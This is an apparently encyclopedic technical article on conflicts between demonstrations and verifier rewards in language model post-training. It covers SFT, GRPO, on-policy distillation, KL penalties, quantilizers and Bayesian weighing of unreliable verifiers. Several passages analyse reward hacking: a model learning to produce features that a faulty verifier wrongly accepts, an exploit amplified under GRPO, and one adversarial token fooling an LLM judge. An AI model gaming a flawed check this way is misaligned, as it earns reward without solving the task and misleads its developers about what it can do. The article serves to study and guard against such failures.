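# Conflicts between demonstrations and verifier rewards in language model training

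## Demonstrations, automated checks and the ways they disagree

A large language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, written π(y | x), which gives the probability of producing the response y to the prompt x. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

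Pretraining on a large body of text gives a model its first policy, which developers then reshape in post-training, mostly with two kinds of signal. A demonstration is a worked response, written by a person or a stronger model, for the model to imitate. A verifier is an automated check that scores the model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Both signals move the policy in roughly the same direction on most prompts, but sometimes the demonstrated answer fails the check, or the check accepts an answer that the demonstrator would never give.

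For example, suppose a bag holds 12 red, 10 blue and 14 green marbles, and the problem is to find the probability that a marble drawn at random is red. Twelve of the 36 marbles are red, so the reference answer, which is stored for the verifier to compare with a response, is 1/3.

### Imitating a demonstration

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a demonstration and raises the probability of each of its tokens. The quantity it minimises is

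loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the t-th token of the demonstration. If the policy gives the next demonstrated token a probability of 0.05, that token adds about 3.0 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds about 0.1. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, put SFT and reinforcement learning into one format, in which a coefficient on each token sets how hard, and in which direction, training pushes that token's probability. For SFT the coefficient is 1 on every token of every demonstration.

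If a demonstrator writes "there are 36 marbles and 12 are red, which makes 12/36", supervised fine-tuning makes the count, the phrasing and the unreduced fraction more likely. It would reinforce a miscount just as strongly, because the loss has no term for correctness. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, compare the method to behaviour cloning in robotics and games, which also learns from expert examples without an explicit reward and depends heavily on their quality.

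### Rewarding what passes a check

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes a verifier for mathematics as a program that extracts part of the response, normalises it and compares it with the reference answer under some notion of equivalence. Other verifiers run the response, as a test suite does with a program, or have a second language model judge it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses these verdicts as its training signal. The model samples several responses to a prompt, the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the update makes the accepted ones more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace the name to the training recipe of a model called Tülu 3. The most common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turns rewards into advantages by comparing each response with the others in its group:

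Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ).

A positive advantage raises the probability of a response and a negative one lowers it. As Wang and colleagues point out, every token in the response gets the same advantage, whatever it contributed. GRPO also limits the size of each step and usually adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

Suppose the model samples four responses to the marble problem. The first counts 36 marbles and answers 1/3. The second counts 36 marbles and stops at 12/36. The third divides the 12 red marbles by the 24 others and answers 1/2. The fourth observes that there are three colours and so answers 1/3, which is the right number for a bad reason. A checker that accepts any form equal to 1/3 hands out rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the three accepted responses get +0.58 each and the rejected one gets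 −1.73. Other rules give other advantages for the same four texts:

| Response | Answer and reasoning must both be right | Any form equal to 1/3 passes | Only the string "1/3" passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts 36, answers 1/3 | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.00 |
| Counts 36, answers 12/36 | +1.00 | +0.58 | −1.00 |
| Divides 12 by 24, answers 1/2 | −1.00 | −1.73 | −1.00 |
| Counts three colours, answers 1/3 | −1.00 | +0.58 | +1.00 |

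Under the strict string rule, training discourages a sound solution that fails the match as strongly as it discourages a wrong one. It also reinforces a lucky guess as strongly as the best response in the group.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the verifier contributes nothing on that prompt, though a demonstration would still contribute. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantages in groups where almost all the rewards are the same, a bias that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes. If a verifier wrongly accepts one response out of 16 and rejects the rest, the accepted response receives an advantage of about +3.9.

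### Imitating a teacher's probabilities

On-policy distillation sits between the two methods. The model in training, the student, writes its own response, as in RLVR. A teacher model then scores each token of it, so the target of imitation is the teacher's token probabilities and no finished demonstration exists. *Muted Distillation* (2026) gives the advantage of a token as

Aₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ) − log π_student(yₜ),

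with both probabilities conditional on the same prompt and the same preceding tokens. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) calls this sampled-token version the most widely adopted one. On average it shrinks the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence from student to teacher, a measure of how far the student puts probability where the teacher does not.

Say the student writes 12/36 and ends its response there. The student gave ending at that point a probability of 0.7, while the teacher, which nearly always goes on to reduce the fraction, gives it 0.1. The end token's advantage is log(0.1/0.7), about −1.95, and the tokens before it may score close to zero. The correction therefore falls where the two models differ, whereas GRPO would have given every token in the response the same advantage.

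Reverse divergence also hardly penalizes a student for dropping some of the teacher's habits, as *Muted Distillation* notes. If a teacher writes 12/36 half the time and 1/3 the other half, a student that always writes 1/3 has a divergence of only 0.69. Under SFT on the same teacher's texts, the loss grows without limit as the student's probability for 12/36 approaches zero. A verifier that accepts only 1/3 therefore conflicts strongly with SFT but only mildly with reverse divergence.

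### How training came to use both signals

InstructGPT, which OpenAI presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), combined imitation with reward. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on human rankings, with a penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model. The mixed objective also had an imitation term, but it used pretraining text, so during reinforcement learning the demonstrations acted only through the starting point and the penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) replaced the learned reward with rules for mathematics, code and logic. A first model, R1-Zero, skipped demonstrations and improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek trained R1 with SFT on a few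 thousand examples, then reinforcement learning, then another round of each. By 2026 developers commonly added distillation at the end. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists SFT, RLVR over many domains, the training of twelve specialists, and on-policy distillation of all twelve into one model. The Reflection team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes SFT and a very large reinforcement learning run, followed by on-policy distillation to merge experts. In *Motif 3* (2026), GRPO produced six of the teachers and SFT the seventh, so the final student learns from both reward-trained and demonstration-trained teachers. Nemotron-Cascade 2, according to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), reuses its own initial SFT model as a teacher after reinforcement learning, so the demonstrations influence the policy again.

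### The ways they part

The simplest cause of a conflict is a wrong demonstration. If a demonstrator divides 24 by 12 and writes 1/2, SFT trains the model to imitate the wrong answer, while any reliable checker rejects it.

The check can also be wrong when the demonstration is right. Rejecting a correct response is called a false negative. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule-based checker that marks 12/36 wrong when the reference answer is 1/3. Whether this happens depends on the software. In Xin's audit, the Math-Verify library, set to read LaTeX, accepted every unreduced fraction, while a checker built around the algebra package SymPy failed to parse them and returned no verdict. If the training code counts a missing verdict as zero, it affects the model in the same way as a rejection.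 *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of answers that take some knowledge of context to match, such as 0.5π and 90°, or "3 hours" and "180 minutes". *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a script that rejects f(x) = 2x against an identical reference because the response put the formula in a box.

A verifier makes the opposite mistake, a false positive, when it accepts a wrong response. Xin found that the SymPy checker tolerates a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it rejects answers that are off by one when the reference is small but accepts them once the reference reaches 10,000. A response of 10,001 then receives full reward, although a careful demonstrator would have written 10,000. Cai and colleagues mention that a single adversarial token can be enough to make a language model judge approve a response. The rates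 of both kinds of mistake vary a great deal and have to be measured through audits.

The lucky guess about three colours is harder to classify. Its answer is correct, so a checker that compares answers works as intended when it accepts the solution. Gupta and Joshi treat this acceptance as correct if the designer meant to reward a correct final answer, and as a false positive if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning. Most demonstrators would refuse to write that solution, so imitation and reward conflict here even though the software has not malfunctioned.

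Demonstrations and checks can also conflict when neither is wrong, because they measure different things. A demonstrator may write three patient sentences for a schoolchild, while the check covers only the final fraction. A terse response with the right fraction earns full reward but looks nothing like the demonstration. DeepSeek faced the same tradeoff between readability and correctness with R1. To stop the model from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language. The reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable text. Both pressures there came from rewards, but training on demonstrations of clean, single-language reasoning involves the same tradeoff.

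A demonstration and an automated check can agree and both be wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) documents a Python exercise on finding the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The dataset's own solution has a bug, and the expected outputs in the extended test suite come from running that solution. As a result, 48 of the 102 expected outputs are wrong. For "Aaa", the expected output is 0, but the correct answer is 1. If the stored solution were used as a demonstration, it would pass the tests, while correct programs would fail. Comparing the demonstration with the check would not reveal the error, because both contain it.

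It also matters whether a verifier's mistakes follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi, who take the distinction from an earlier experiment, call an error systematic when it depends on a feature of the response, such as a format or a keyword, and random when it doesn't. The rejection of 12/36 is a systematic error that a model can harmlessly learn to avoid by reducing its fractions. But if a verifier systematically accepts wrong answers that have a certain feature, and the model can produce that feature often enough for training to reinforce it, the model can earn reward without solving the problem.

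### Fixed demonstrations and the model's own responses

If a demonstration exists before training starts, running the verifier on it can reveal a disagreement in advance, but the ordinary pipeline does not require this check. SFT never calls the verifier, and RLVR scores only what the model samples, but both update the same parameters. If the demonstrations stop at 12/36 and the checker accepts only "1/3", SFT first makes the unreduced form likely and reinforcement learning then makes it less likely, provided that the model sometimes writes 1/3. If it never does, all the rewards and advantages are zero, so the verifier's rejections do not correct the habit learned from the demonstrations. The penalty for drifting from a reference model can further preserve the habit, though this varies with the recipe. In R1's first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek gave the penalty a weight of 0.001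 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the reference changed along with the model. Some newer methods use demonstrations and rewarded attempts in the same stage, where both can influence training on one prompt at once.

Other conflicts arise over responses that the model has just written and no demonstrator has seen. On-policy distillation makes these possible because the teacher scores every token the student writes. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) contrasts this dense signal with a verifier's single outcome. Suppose the student again stops at 12/36, but the verifier now accepts equivalent forms. The verifier's advantage for the response is +0.58, and the teacher's advantage for the token that ends it is −1.95. If a training run adds the two, the total is −1.37, and the model becomes less likely to stop there even though the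 verifier accepted the answer. The total would stay negative if the verifier's weight were doubled, but would become positive if it were quadrupled.

After training on such cases, one can measure which signal the model follows by sampling from it and counting how often it writes 12/36. That count doesn't show what the model learned from the conflict. A model that has switched to 1/3 may have learned to reduce fractions, to guess the form in which a checker stores its answers, or to give demonstrations little weight wherever a check exists. All three produce the same response to the marble problem, but they lead to different responses when the user asks for the unreduced fraction, or when the checker is wrong and the demonstrator is right.

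## Theory: what a combined objective settles on

Suppose a demonstrator gives 12/36 as the final answer to the marble problem, while the verifier accepts only the string "1/3". Training on both signals shifts the model's probabilities until their effects cancel or one answer has replaced the other. A little algebra gives this endpoint, which depends partly on seemingly technical details, such as whether the algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation.

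### The reward implicit in a demonstration

Reinforcement learning follows the gradient of the expected reward, which is an average over the model's own samples:

∇J = E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ].

SFT averages over demonstrations instead. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, convert the second kind of average into the first. They write the gradient for a demonstration y* as a sum over all possible responses, in which an indicator 1[y = y*] is zero for every response but one. Multiplying and dividing each term by π(y | x) then gives

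∇ log π(y* | x) = E_{y∼π}[ (1[y = y*] / π(y | x)) ∇ log π(y | x) ].

The fraction takes the place of the reward, so SFT is a policy gradient with an implicit reward of 1/π(y* | x) for the demonstration and zero for everything else, including correct solutions that are worded differently. The implicit reward is 100 if the model gives the demonstration a probability of 0.01, and 2 if the probability is 0.5.

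Wu and colleagues blame this weighting for unstable training and poor generalization, because the reward becomes very large for demonstrations to which the model assigns low probability. But the model would very rarely generate such a response, which limits the average effect. For a single token, SFT pushes up the logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) with a strength of 1 − π, which is 0.99 for a token of probability 0.01 and 0.1 for one of probability 0.9, so it pushes hardest on unlikely demonstrations. An ordinary reward of 1 for the same token pushes with an average strength of π(1 − π), which is about 0.01 and 0.09 for those two probabilities, so rewarding an unlikely response has very little effect on average.

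Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token and treats the multiplier as a constant. This cancels the 1/π and leaves an implicit reward of 1, as if a verifier accepted only the demonstration. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% on five benchmarks before training. After training on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions, it averaged 18.0% with SFT and 31.6% with DFT. The derivation explains only part of this gain, because it concerns whole responses and DFT weights individual tokens. When Wu and colleagues weighted whole responses by their probability, the average stayed at 15.8%, because those probabilities are so small that almost no training signal remains.

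DFT did worse than SFT on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries. SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, and DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues suggest that DFT reinforces the model's existing predictions. The model may assign a demonstrated token low probability because the demonstrator made a mistake or because the model hasn't learned a fact, and DFT reduces the token's weight in either case.

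Demonstrations also contain reasoning, which a check on the final answer ignores. *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (2026) splits the SFT loss on a worked solution into three parts. The first is the negative log of the model's total probability of reaching the right answer, by any reasoning. The second measures how far the annotator's reasoning departs from the reasoning the model would use to reach that answer. The third is the variety in the annotator's reasoning, which training cannot change. An exact-match reward depends only on the probability of the right answer. SFT can therefore keep changing a model that always answers correctly, until its reasoning resembles the annotator's.

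### Two answers and one weight

Let p be the probability that the model answers 12/36, and let 1/3 take the rest, ignoring all other responses. Give imitation a weight w and reward a weight 1 − w. The demonstrated answer contributes log p, and the expected reward is 1 − p, so training maximises

w log p + (1 − w)(1 − p).

The derivative is w/p − (1 − w), which is zero at p = w/(1 − w). When w is one half or more this ratio reaches 1, and the demonstrated answer takes everything. The optimum is therefore

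p = min(1, w/(1 − w)).

At w = 0.3, p is 0.43, so the model answers 12/36 on 43% of its attempts and 1/3 on the rest. More training does not change this while the weight stays fixed, because the model is already at the optimum. If the user accepts only one of the answers, the model will still sometimes give the other.

The hedge comes from the logarithm, whose slope grows without limit as p approaches zero. If we treat each answer as a single token, the objective under DFT becomes wp + (1 − w)(1 − p), which is linear in p. The probability of the demonstrated answer therefore goes to 0 when w is below one half and to 1 when w is above it.

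Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat SFT and reinforcement learning as parts of one objective: expected reward minus μ times the model's divergence from the demonstrations. They conclude that the two can train jointly "without intrinsic conflict". For the marble problem their divergence is −log p, so their objective is the one above with μ = w/(1 − w). Although the two terms belong to one objective, their gradients point in opposite directions at every p between 0 and 1 and cancel at the optimum. On prompts where the demonstration passes the check, both gradients push toward the same answer and the weight matters much less. How often they oppose each other in a full-size model has to be measured.

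### What the division by the standard deviation changes

GRPO divides by a standard deviation that equals √(s(1 − s)) in a very large group, where s is the probability that the verifier accepts a response. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that this division makes GRPO perform gradient ascent on 2 arcsin √s instead of s. The derivative of 2 arcsin √s is 1/√(s(1 − s)), the factor that the division introduces.

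With reward alone, the change does not affect the optimum. Davis and Recht point out that both functions increase with s, so a sufficiently flexible model maximises either one by putting all its probability on accepted answers. Adding an imitation term removes this equivalence, because the division rescales only the reward. Yao, Wang and colleagues make the same point about the penalty for drifting from a reference model in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). GRPO's scaling multiplies the reward's gradient by a factor that varies from prompt to prompt, but leaves the penalty's gradient unchanged.

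For the marble problem s = 1 − p, and the objective becomes w log p + 2(1 − w) arcsin √(1 − p). At the optimum w/p equals (1 − w)/√(p(1 − p)), and squaring both sides gives

p = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²).

Groups are small in practice, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the exact update for a group of any size G. If the verifier accepts k of the G responses, the update moves the model from the average rejected response toward the average accepted one, with a strength of √(k(G − k))/G. The third column below shows how often the trained model would still write 12/36 when this update is averaged over random groups of eight.

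| Weight on imitation | Plain expected reward | GRPO, groups of 8 | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

At a weight of 0.4, the model trained with plain reward mostly gives the demonstrator's answer, while either GRPO model mostly gives the verifier's. Both the normalization and the group size therefore affect which answer the model favours. In groups of two, the average GRPO update equals the plain one, so the result matches the second column. Some developers use Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, to stop training from favouring very easy and very hard prompts. If the run also imitates demonstrations, switching to Dr. GRPO gives them more influence wherever they conflict with the verifier.

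These formulas leave out clipping, the drift penalty, and parameter sharing across prompts, but two experiments without demonstrations suggest the effect survives in trained models. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) adds a diversity bonus to the reward, so that two answers keep some probability at the end of training. In one configuration, the calculated share of the best answer fell from 0.875 to 0.686 when GRPO divided by the standard deviation, and a 9-billion-parameter model trained that way ended at 0.695. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events under scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. With the division, the model's stated probabilities became too extreme, although it picked the right outcome about as often as without the division.

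### Demonstrations first, reward second

Many pipelines finish SFT before reinforcement learning begins, and the demonstrations then act through the starting point and through a penalty, of weight b, on divergence from the SFT model. In the standard form of the objective, training maximises

E_{y∼π}[ r(y) ] − b · KL(π ‖ π_SFT).

The solution has a closed form, for which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof:

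π(y) = π_SFT(y) e^{r(y)/b} / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals b log Z minus b times the divergence of π from this distribution. Since log Z is a constant, the best policy is the one that brings the divergence to zero. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

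If 1/3 earns a reward of 1 and 12/36 earns 0, Z cancels in the ratio of their probabilities, and the odds of 1/3 against 12/36 are the SFT model's odds multiplied by e^{1/b}. If the verifier makes random mistakes, the exponent shrinks to J/b, where J is one minus the sum of its false-positive and false-negative rates.

If SFT gives the verifier's answer, 1/3, a probability of 5%, its odds are 1 to 19. A penalty weight of 1 multiplies those odds by 2.7, which raises the probability to only 12.5%. The two answers are equally likely at a weight of about 0.34, and at a weight of 0.1 the odds are multiplied by about 22,000.

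GRPO's usual penalty behaves differently. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) finds that, where training settles, the penalty's gradient matches that of the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_SFT ‖ π). SFT on texts sampled from the SFT model would minimise the same divergence, so the penalty amounts to continued imitation of that model. The last column of the table uses the paper's formula for two answers and very large groups.

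| Penalty weight b | Probability of 1/3, plain reward and standard KL | Probability of 1/3, GRPO with its usual penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 74% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 99.1% |

Vojnovic and Yun also prove that under GRPO the accepted answer ends with a probability of at least 1/(1 + b²), as long as its starting probability was above zero. If the SFT model wrote 1/3 once in a million attempts, then with b = 0.25 the standard objective would raise that answer's probability to about 0.005%, while GRPO's would raise it to about 94%. The strength of the demonstrators' preference therefore hardly matters under GRPO. The bound matches the earlier formula for mixed training when b = w/(1 − w).

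Typical penalty weights are much smaller than those in the table. Vojnovic and Yun cite a default of 0.04 in Hugging Face's training library, and DeepSeek used 0.001 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage. At either value, the theory predicts that in nearly every conflict the model will learn to give the answer that the verifier accepts, as long as it sometimes writes that answer during training and training runs to the end.

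### Answers the model never tries

The closed form multiplies the starting probability, so an answer that starts at zero stays there. A language model rarely gives a response a probability of exactly zero, but it learns only from the responses it samples. If the SFT model writes 1/3 with a probability of 5%, then 66% of groups of eight won't contain it, and the verifier has no effect on those steps. With a starting probability of one in 10,000, the model would need about 1,250 groups on this prompt, on average, to produce the accepted answer once. Most runs would therefore never reach the 94% in the previous example.

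Groups of this kind are common even without a conflict. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong, based on the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset. Davis and Recht conclude that no version of policy gradient can make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer. In ordinary training, an engineer can get around this by adding a demonstration. Here the demonstration makes the problem worse, because each step of SFT on 12/36 lowers the probability of 1/3 and makes a useful group less likely.

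Reducing the penalty will not help if the accepted answer never appears, though larger groups or a less thorough round of SFT might.

### Whether one stage can leave the other intact

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, argue that the second stage damages the work of the first in either order. Their first theorem assumes that SFT has matched the distribution of the demonstrations exactly and that reinforcement learning then reaches the exact optimum of the penalized objective. The loss on the demonstrations then rises by

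C = log Z − (1/b) E[r],

averaged over prompts, with the expected reward taken over the demonstrations. Jensen's inequality shows that C is never negative. If demonstrators write 12/36 in 95% of cases and 1/3 in the others, and b is 0.25, the loss rises from 0.20 to 1.30.

Niu and colleagues describe the increase as strictly positive whenever reinforcement learning yields a nontrivial gain in reward, but the theorem as stated proves only that it is zero or more. Most of the conclusion also follows from the first assumption, because a model that matches the demonstrations exactly already has the lowest possible loss, which no later change can reduce. If SFT stops earlier, reinforcement learning can lower the loss by making demonstrated answers that pass the check more likely. In the sharpest form of the conflict, where every demonstrator writes 12/36, the increase is zero because the SFT model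 never produces 1/3 and reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce.

The second theorem covers SFT after reinforcement learning. It assumes that reinforcement learning ended at a local maximum of the reward, that SFT moves the policy by at least some minimum amount, and that reward falls at least in proportion to the distance moved. These assumptions directly imply that SFT lowers reward. The last assumption is strong, because many differently worded solutions can earn full reward, and SFT can shift probability among them without lowering reward.

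To test the theorems, Niu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B to judge whether sentences from the CoLA dataset are grammatical. When they ran GRPO after two epochs of SFT, the loss on held-out demonstrations jumped and eventually exceeded the untrained model's. When they ran SFT after GRPO, the average reward (+1 for a correct label in any format and −1 otherwise) dropped to 0.343, below the untrained model's 0.385.

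The demonstrations and the reward in this experiment used the same labels, so they never conflicted over an answer. The damage must have come from something else, such as differences in format or in how sharply each method concentrates probability. The experiment is evidence that one training stage can disturb another even when both favor the same answers, at least in one small model on one task. It does not measure the effect of conflicting labels.

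### Imitation as a restraint on a faulty reward

A strong pull toward the demonstrations can limit what the model learns from the verifier, but it also protects the model when the verifier is wrong. Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, proposed in 2016, are a simple version of this idea. A quantilizer ranks the responses of a trusted base policy by their score, keeps the top fraction q of the base policy's probability, and samples from what remains. No response can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. So for any nonnegative measure of harm, the expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's, even if nobody knows which responses are harmful.

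If q = 0.1 and the base policy writes 1/3 in 5% of responses, the top tenth contains all the 1/3 responses and an equal number of 12/36 responses, so the quantilizer gives each answer half the time. If the verifier also accepts an exploit that the base policy produces once in a million responses, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 produces it at most once in 10,000.

The standard KL penalty gives a similar guarantee with e^{1/b} in place of 1/q, since rewards lie between 0 and 1. The factor is 55 at b = 0.25 and about 22,000 at b = 0.1, which would let the one-in-a-million exploit rise to about 2% if the verifier rejected everything else. GRPO's usual penalty has no such limit, and by Vojnovic and Yun's bound the exploit would end at 99% or more if it turned up during training. So two penalties with the same weight can differ greatly in how well they protect against a false positive.

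The restraint also applies to correct answers that the demonstrators rarely give. *GIFT* (2026) argues that ordinary SFT can collapse a model onto its demonstrations, so that the later KL penalty punishes any exploration and severely limits reinforcement learning. Quantilizers have the same limitation because, if the demonstrators are usually wrong, most of the base policy's output is wrong too, and a cautious choice of q preserves much of that wrong output.

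It is also unclear how much protection the penalty adds in practice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that, at a given distance from the starting model, explicit KL penalties increased the proxy reward (the score used in training) but not the true reward. Stopping training early at a chosen distance worked about as well.

Another problem is that the base policy is only a learned copy of the demonstrator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that staying close to a Bayesian imitator, which averages over its hypotheses about the demonstrator, does not guarantee staying close to the demonstrator. Suppose the imitator is 90% sure that the demonstrator never writes a certain wrong answer, and puts the other 10% on the demonstrator writing it half the time. On average, it gives the answer a probability of 5%. If the verifier accepts only that answer, reinforcement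 learning with b = 0.25 amplifies the imitator's uncertainty, raising the probability to 74% even though the demonstrator may never have written the answer.

The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator, which gives each response the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. The leftover probability goes to requesting the demonstrator's help. If both hypotheses in the example are plausible enough, the wrong answer gets zero probability, and no reward can make the model give it. The paper proves that, for a sufficiently low plausibility threshold, a penalty toward this imitator restrains the model at least as strongly as a penalty toward the demonstrator's true policy would. The method requires continued human oversight. In the extreme case, the imitator gives every response zero probability, and no policy has a finite divergence from it.

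## Theory: weighing two sources that both make mistakes

Weights and penalties determine which answer a model ends up giving, whether or not that answer is right. To estimate which answer is right, one can treat the demonstration and the verifier's verdict as two unreliable reports about the same fact and combine them with Bayes' rule.

### When a rejected demonstration is probably right

Let a be the probability that a demonstration is right, and let FN and FP be the verifier's false-negative and false-positive rates. A demonstration is right and rejected with probability a·FN, and wrong and rejected with probability (1 − a)(1 − FP). Among rejected demonstrations, the share that are right is therefore

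P(right | rejected) = a·FN / (a·FN + (1 − a)(1 − FP)).

Suppose 900 of 1,000 demonstrations are right and the verifier has a false-positive rate of 1%. If its false-negative rate is 10%, it rejects 90 of the right demonstrations and 99 of the 100 wrong ones, so 48% of the rejected demonstrations are right. If its false-negative rate is 45%, it rejects 405 right ones and the same 99 wrong ones, so 80% are right. The disagreement looks the same in both cases, but the verifier is more likely to be right when its false-negative rate is below 11%, and the demonstrator is more likely to be right when it is above 11%.

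| Demonstrators right | FN = 0.02 (J = 0.97) | FN = 0.10 (J = 0.89) | FN = 0.45 (J = 0.54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

RLVR usually involves a second verdict, because the model learns only if the verifier accepts some answer other than the demonstration. Suppose only one answer can be right: the demonstrator's with probability 90%, the model's with 5%, and neither with 5%. The verifier has a false-negative rate of 45% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If it rejects the demonstration, the probability that the demonstration is right falls to 80%. If it also accepts the model's answer, and its errors on the two answers are independent, that probability falls to 13%. With a false-positive rate of 30%, the probability after both verdicts would be 80%.

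### When the mistakes are connected

These calculations assume conditional independence, meaning that once we know whether a response is right, nothing else about the prompt, the demonstrator or the wording affects the verdict. Real checkers often violate this. Suppose 9% of the right demonstrations end in an unreduced fraction, which the checker always rejects, and the checker rejects 1% of the other right demonstrations. Its average false-negative rate is 10%, so the formula gives every rejected demonstration a 0.48 probability of being right. The correct probability is 0.90 for a demonstration that ends in an unreduced fraction, the same as before the verdict, and 0.08 for any other rejected demonstration.

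Demonstrators and verifiers can also share mistakes, as in the Python exercise whose expected outputs came from its own faulty solution. If shared mistakes led a verifier with a 10% false-negative rate to accept half of all wrong demonstrations, a rejected demonstration would be right 64% of the time instead of 48%, and an accepted one would be right 94% of the time instead of 99.9%.

The two verdicts may also share a cause, since a wrong reference answer can make the verifier both reject the demonstration and accept the model's answer. If all the false negatives come from wrong references, and half of those references match the model's wrong answer, the 0.13 above rises to 0.84.

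Repetition causes the same problem. If a model writes 12/36 eight times and the verifier rejects all eight, treating the verdicts as independent lowers the estimated probability that 12/36 is right from 0.80 to about 0.02. But a deterministic checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer, so the last seven verdicts add no information. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this dependence in 24,998 groups of eight responses from a small Qwen model. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, which makes eight verdicts equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was 0.47 for fractions and close to zero for answers with units. Some of the correlation may come from the difficulty of the prompt, which all eight responses share, and Xin doesn't separate this from the effect of repeated answers.

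### Estimating error rates without an answer key

The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene studied a similar problem in 1979, in which clinicians recorded different things about the same patients. Their method starts with a guess at each patient's true condition, uses it to estimate each clinician's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. It needs several observers whose errors are independent given the patient's true condition.

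With only one demonstrator and one verifier, we can't work out how often each is wrong from the rejection rate alone. In the first example, the verifier rejected 18.9% of the demonstrations, and 48% of those rejected were right. It would reject the same share if demonstrators were right only 82% of the time and the verifier's error rates were both 1%, but then just 4% of the rejected demonstrations would be right.

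More training data of the same kind doesn't help either. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) consider a verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. The full training record, with every prompt, response, verdict and gradient, has the same distribution whether or not some of the accepted responses are wrong. A monitor that uses only this record therefore raises the alarm equally often in both cases. They also prove that no correction based on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without making correct responses rarer. They propose auditing some accepted responses for correctness. A demonstration on the same prompt also provides outside information, though it is wrong with probability 1 − a.

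### Two sources of evidence about one reward

The demonstrator and the designer of a check may also disagree about what is wanted, such as whether a fraction should be reduced. The unknown is then a reward function rather than an answer. Inverse reward design (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes down as evidence about the reward the designer has in mind. As *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) summarises it, the probability that the designer writes a particular reward is proportional to e raised to the true return of the behaviour that reward produces in the training environment.

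Suppose a developer tested the strict "1/3" checker only on responses that happened to reduce their fractions. A checker that accepts any equal form would have given the same results, so the developer had no reason to prefer either one. The strict rule is therefore not evidence that the developer objects to 12/36, even though the verifier rejects it.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret many kinds of behaviour in this way, including demonstrations, comparisons and switching a robot off. Each is a choice that a person makes, often implicitly, in view of one underlying reward. If the demonstration D and the verifier V are independent given that reward R, Bayes' rule combines them as

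P(R | D, V) ∝ P(R) · P(D | R) · P(V | R).

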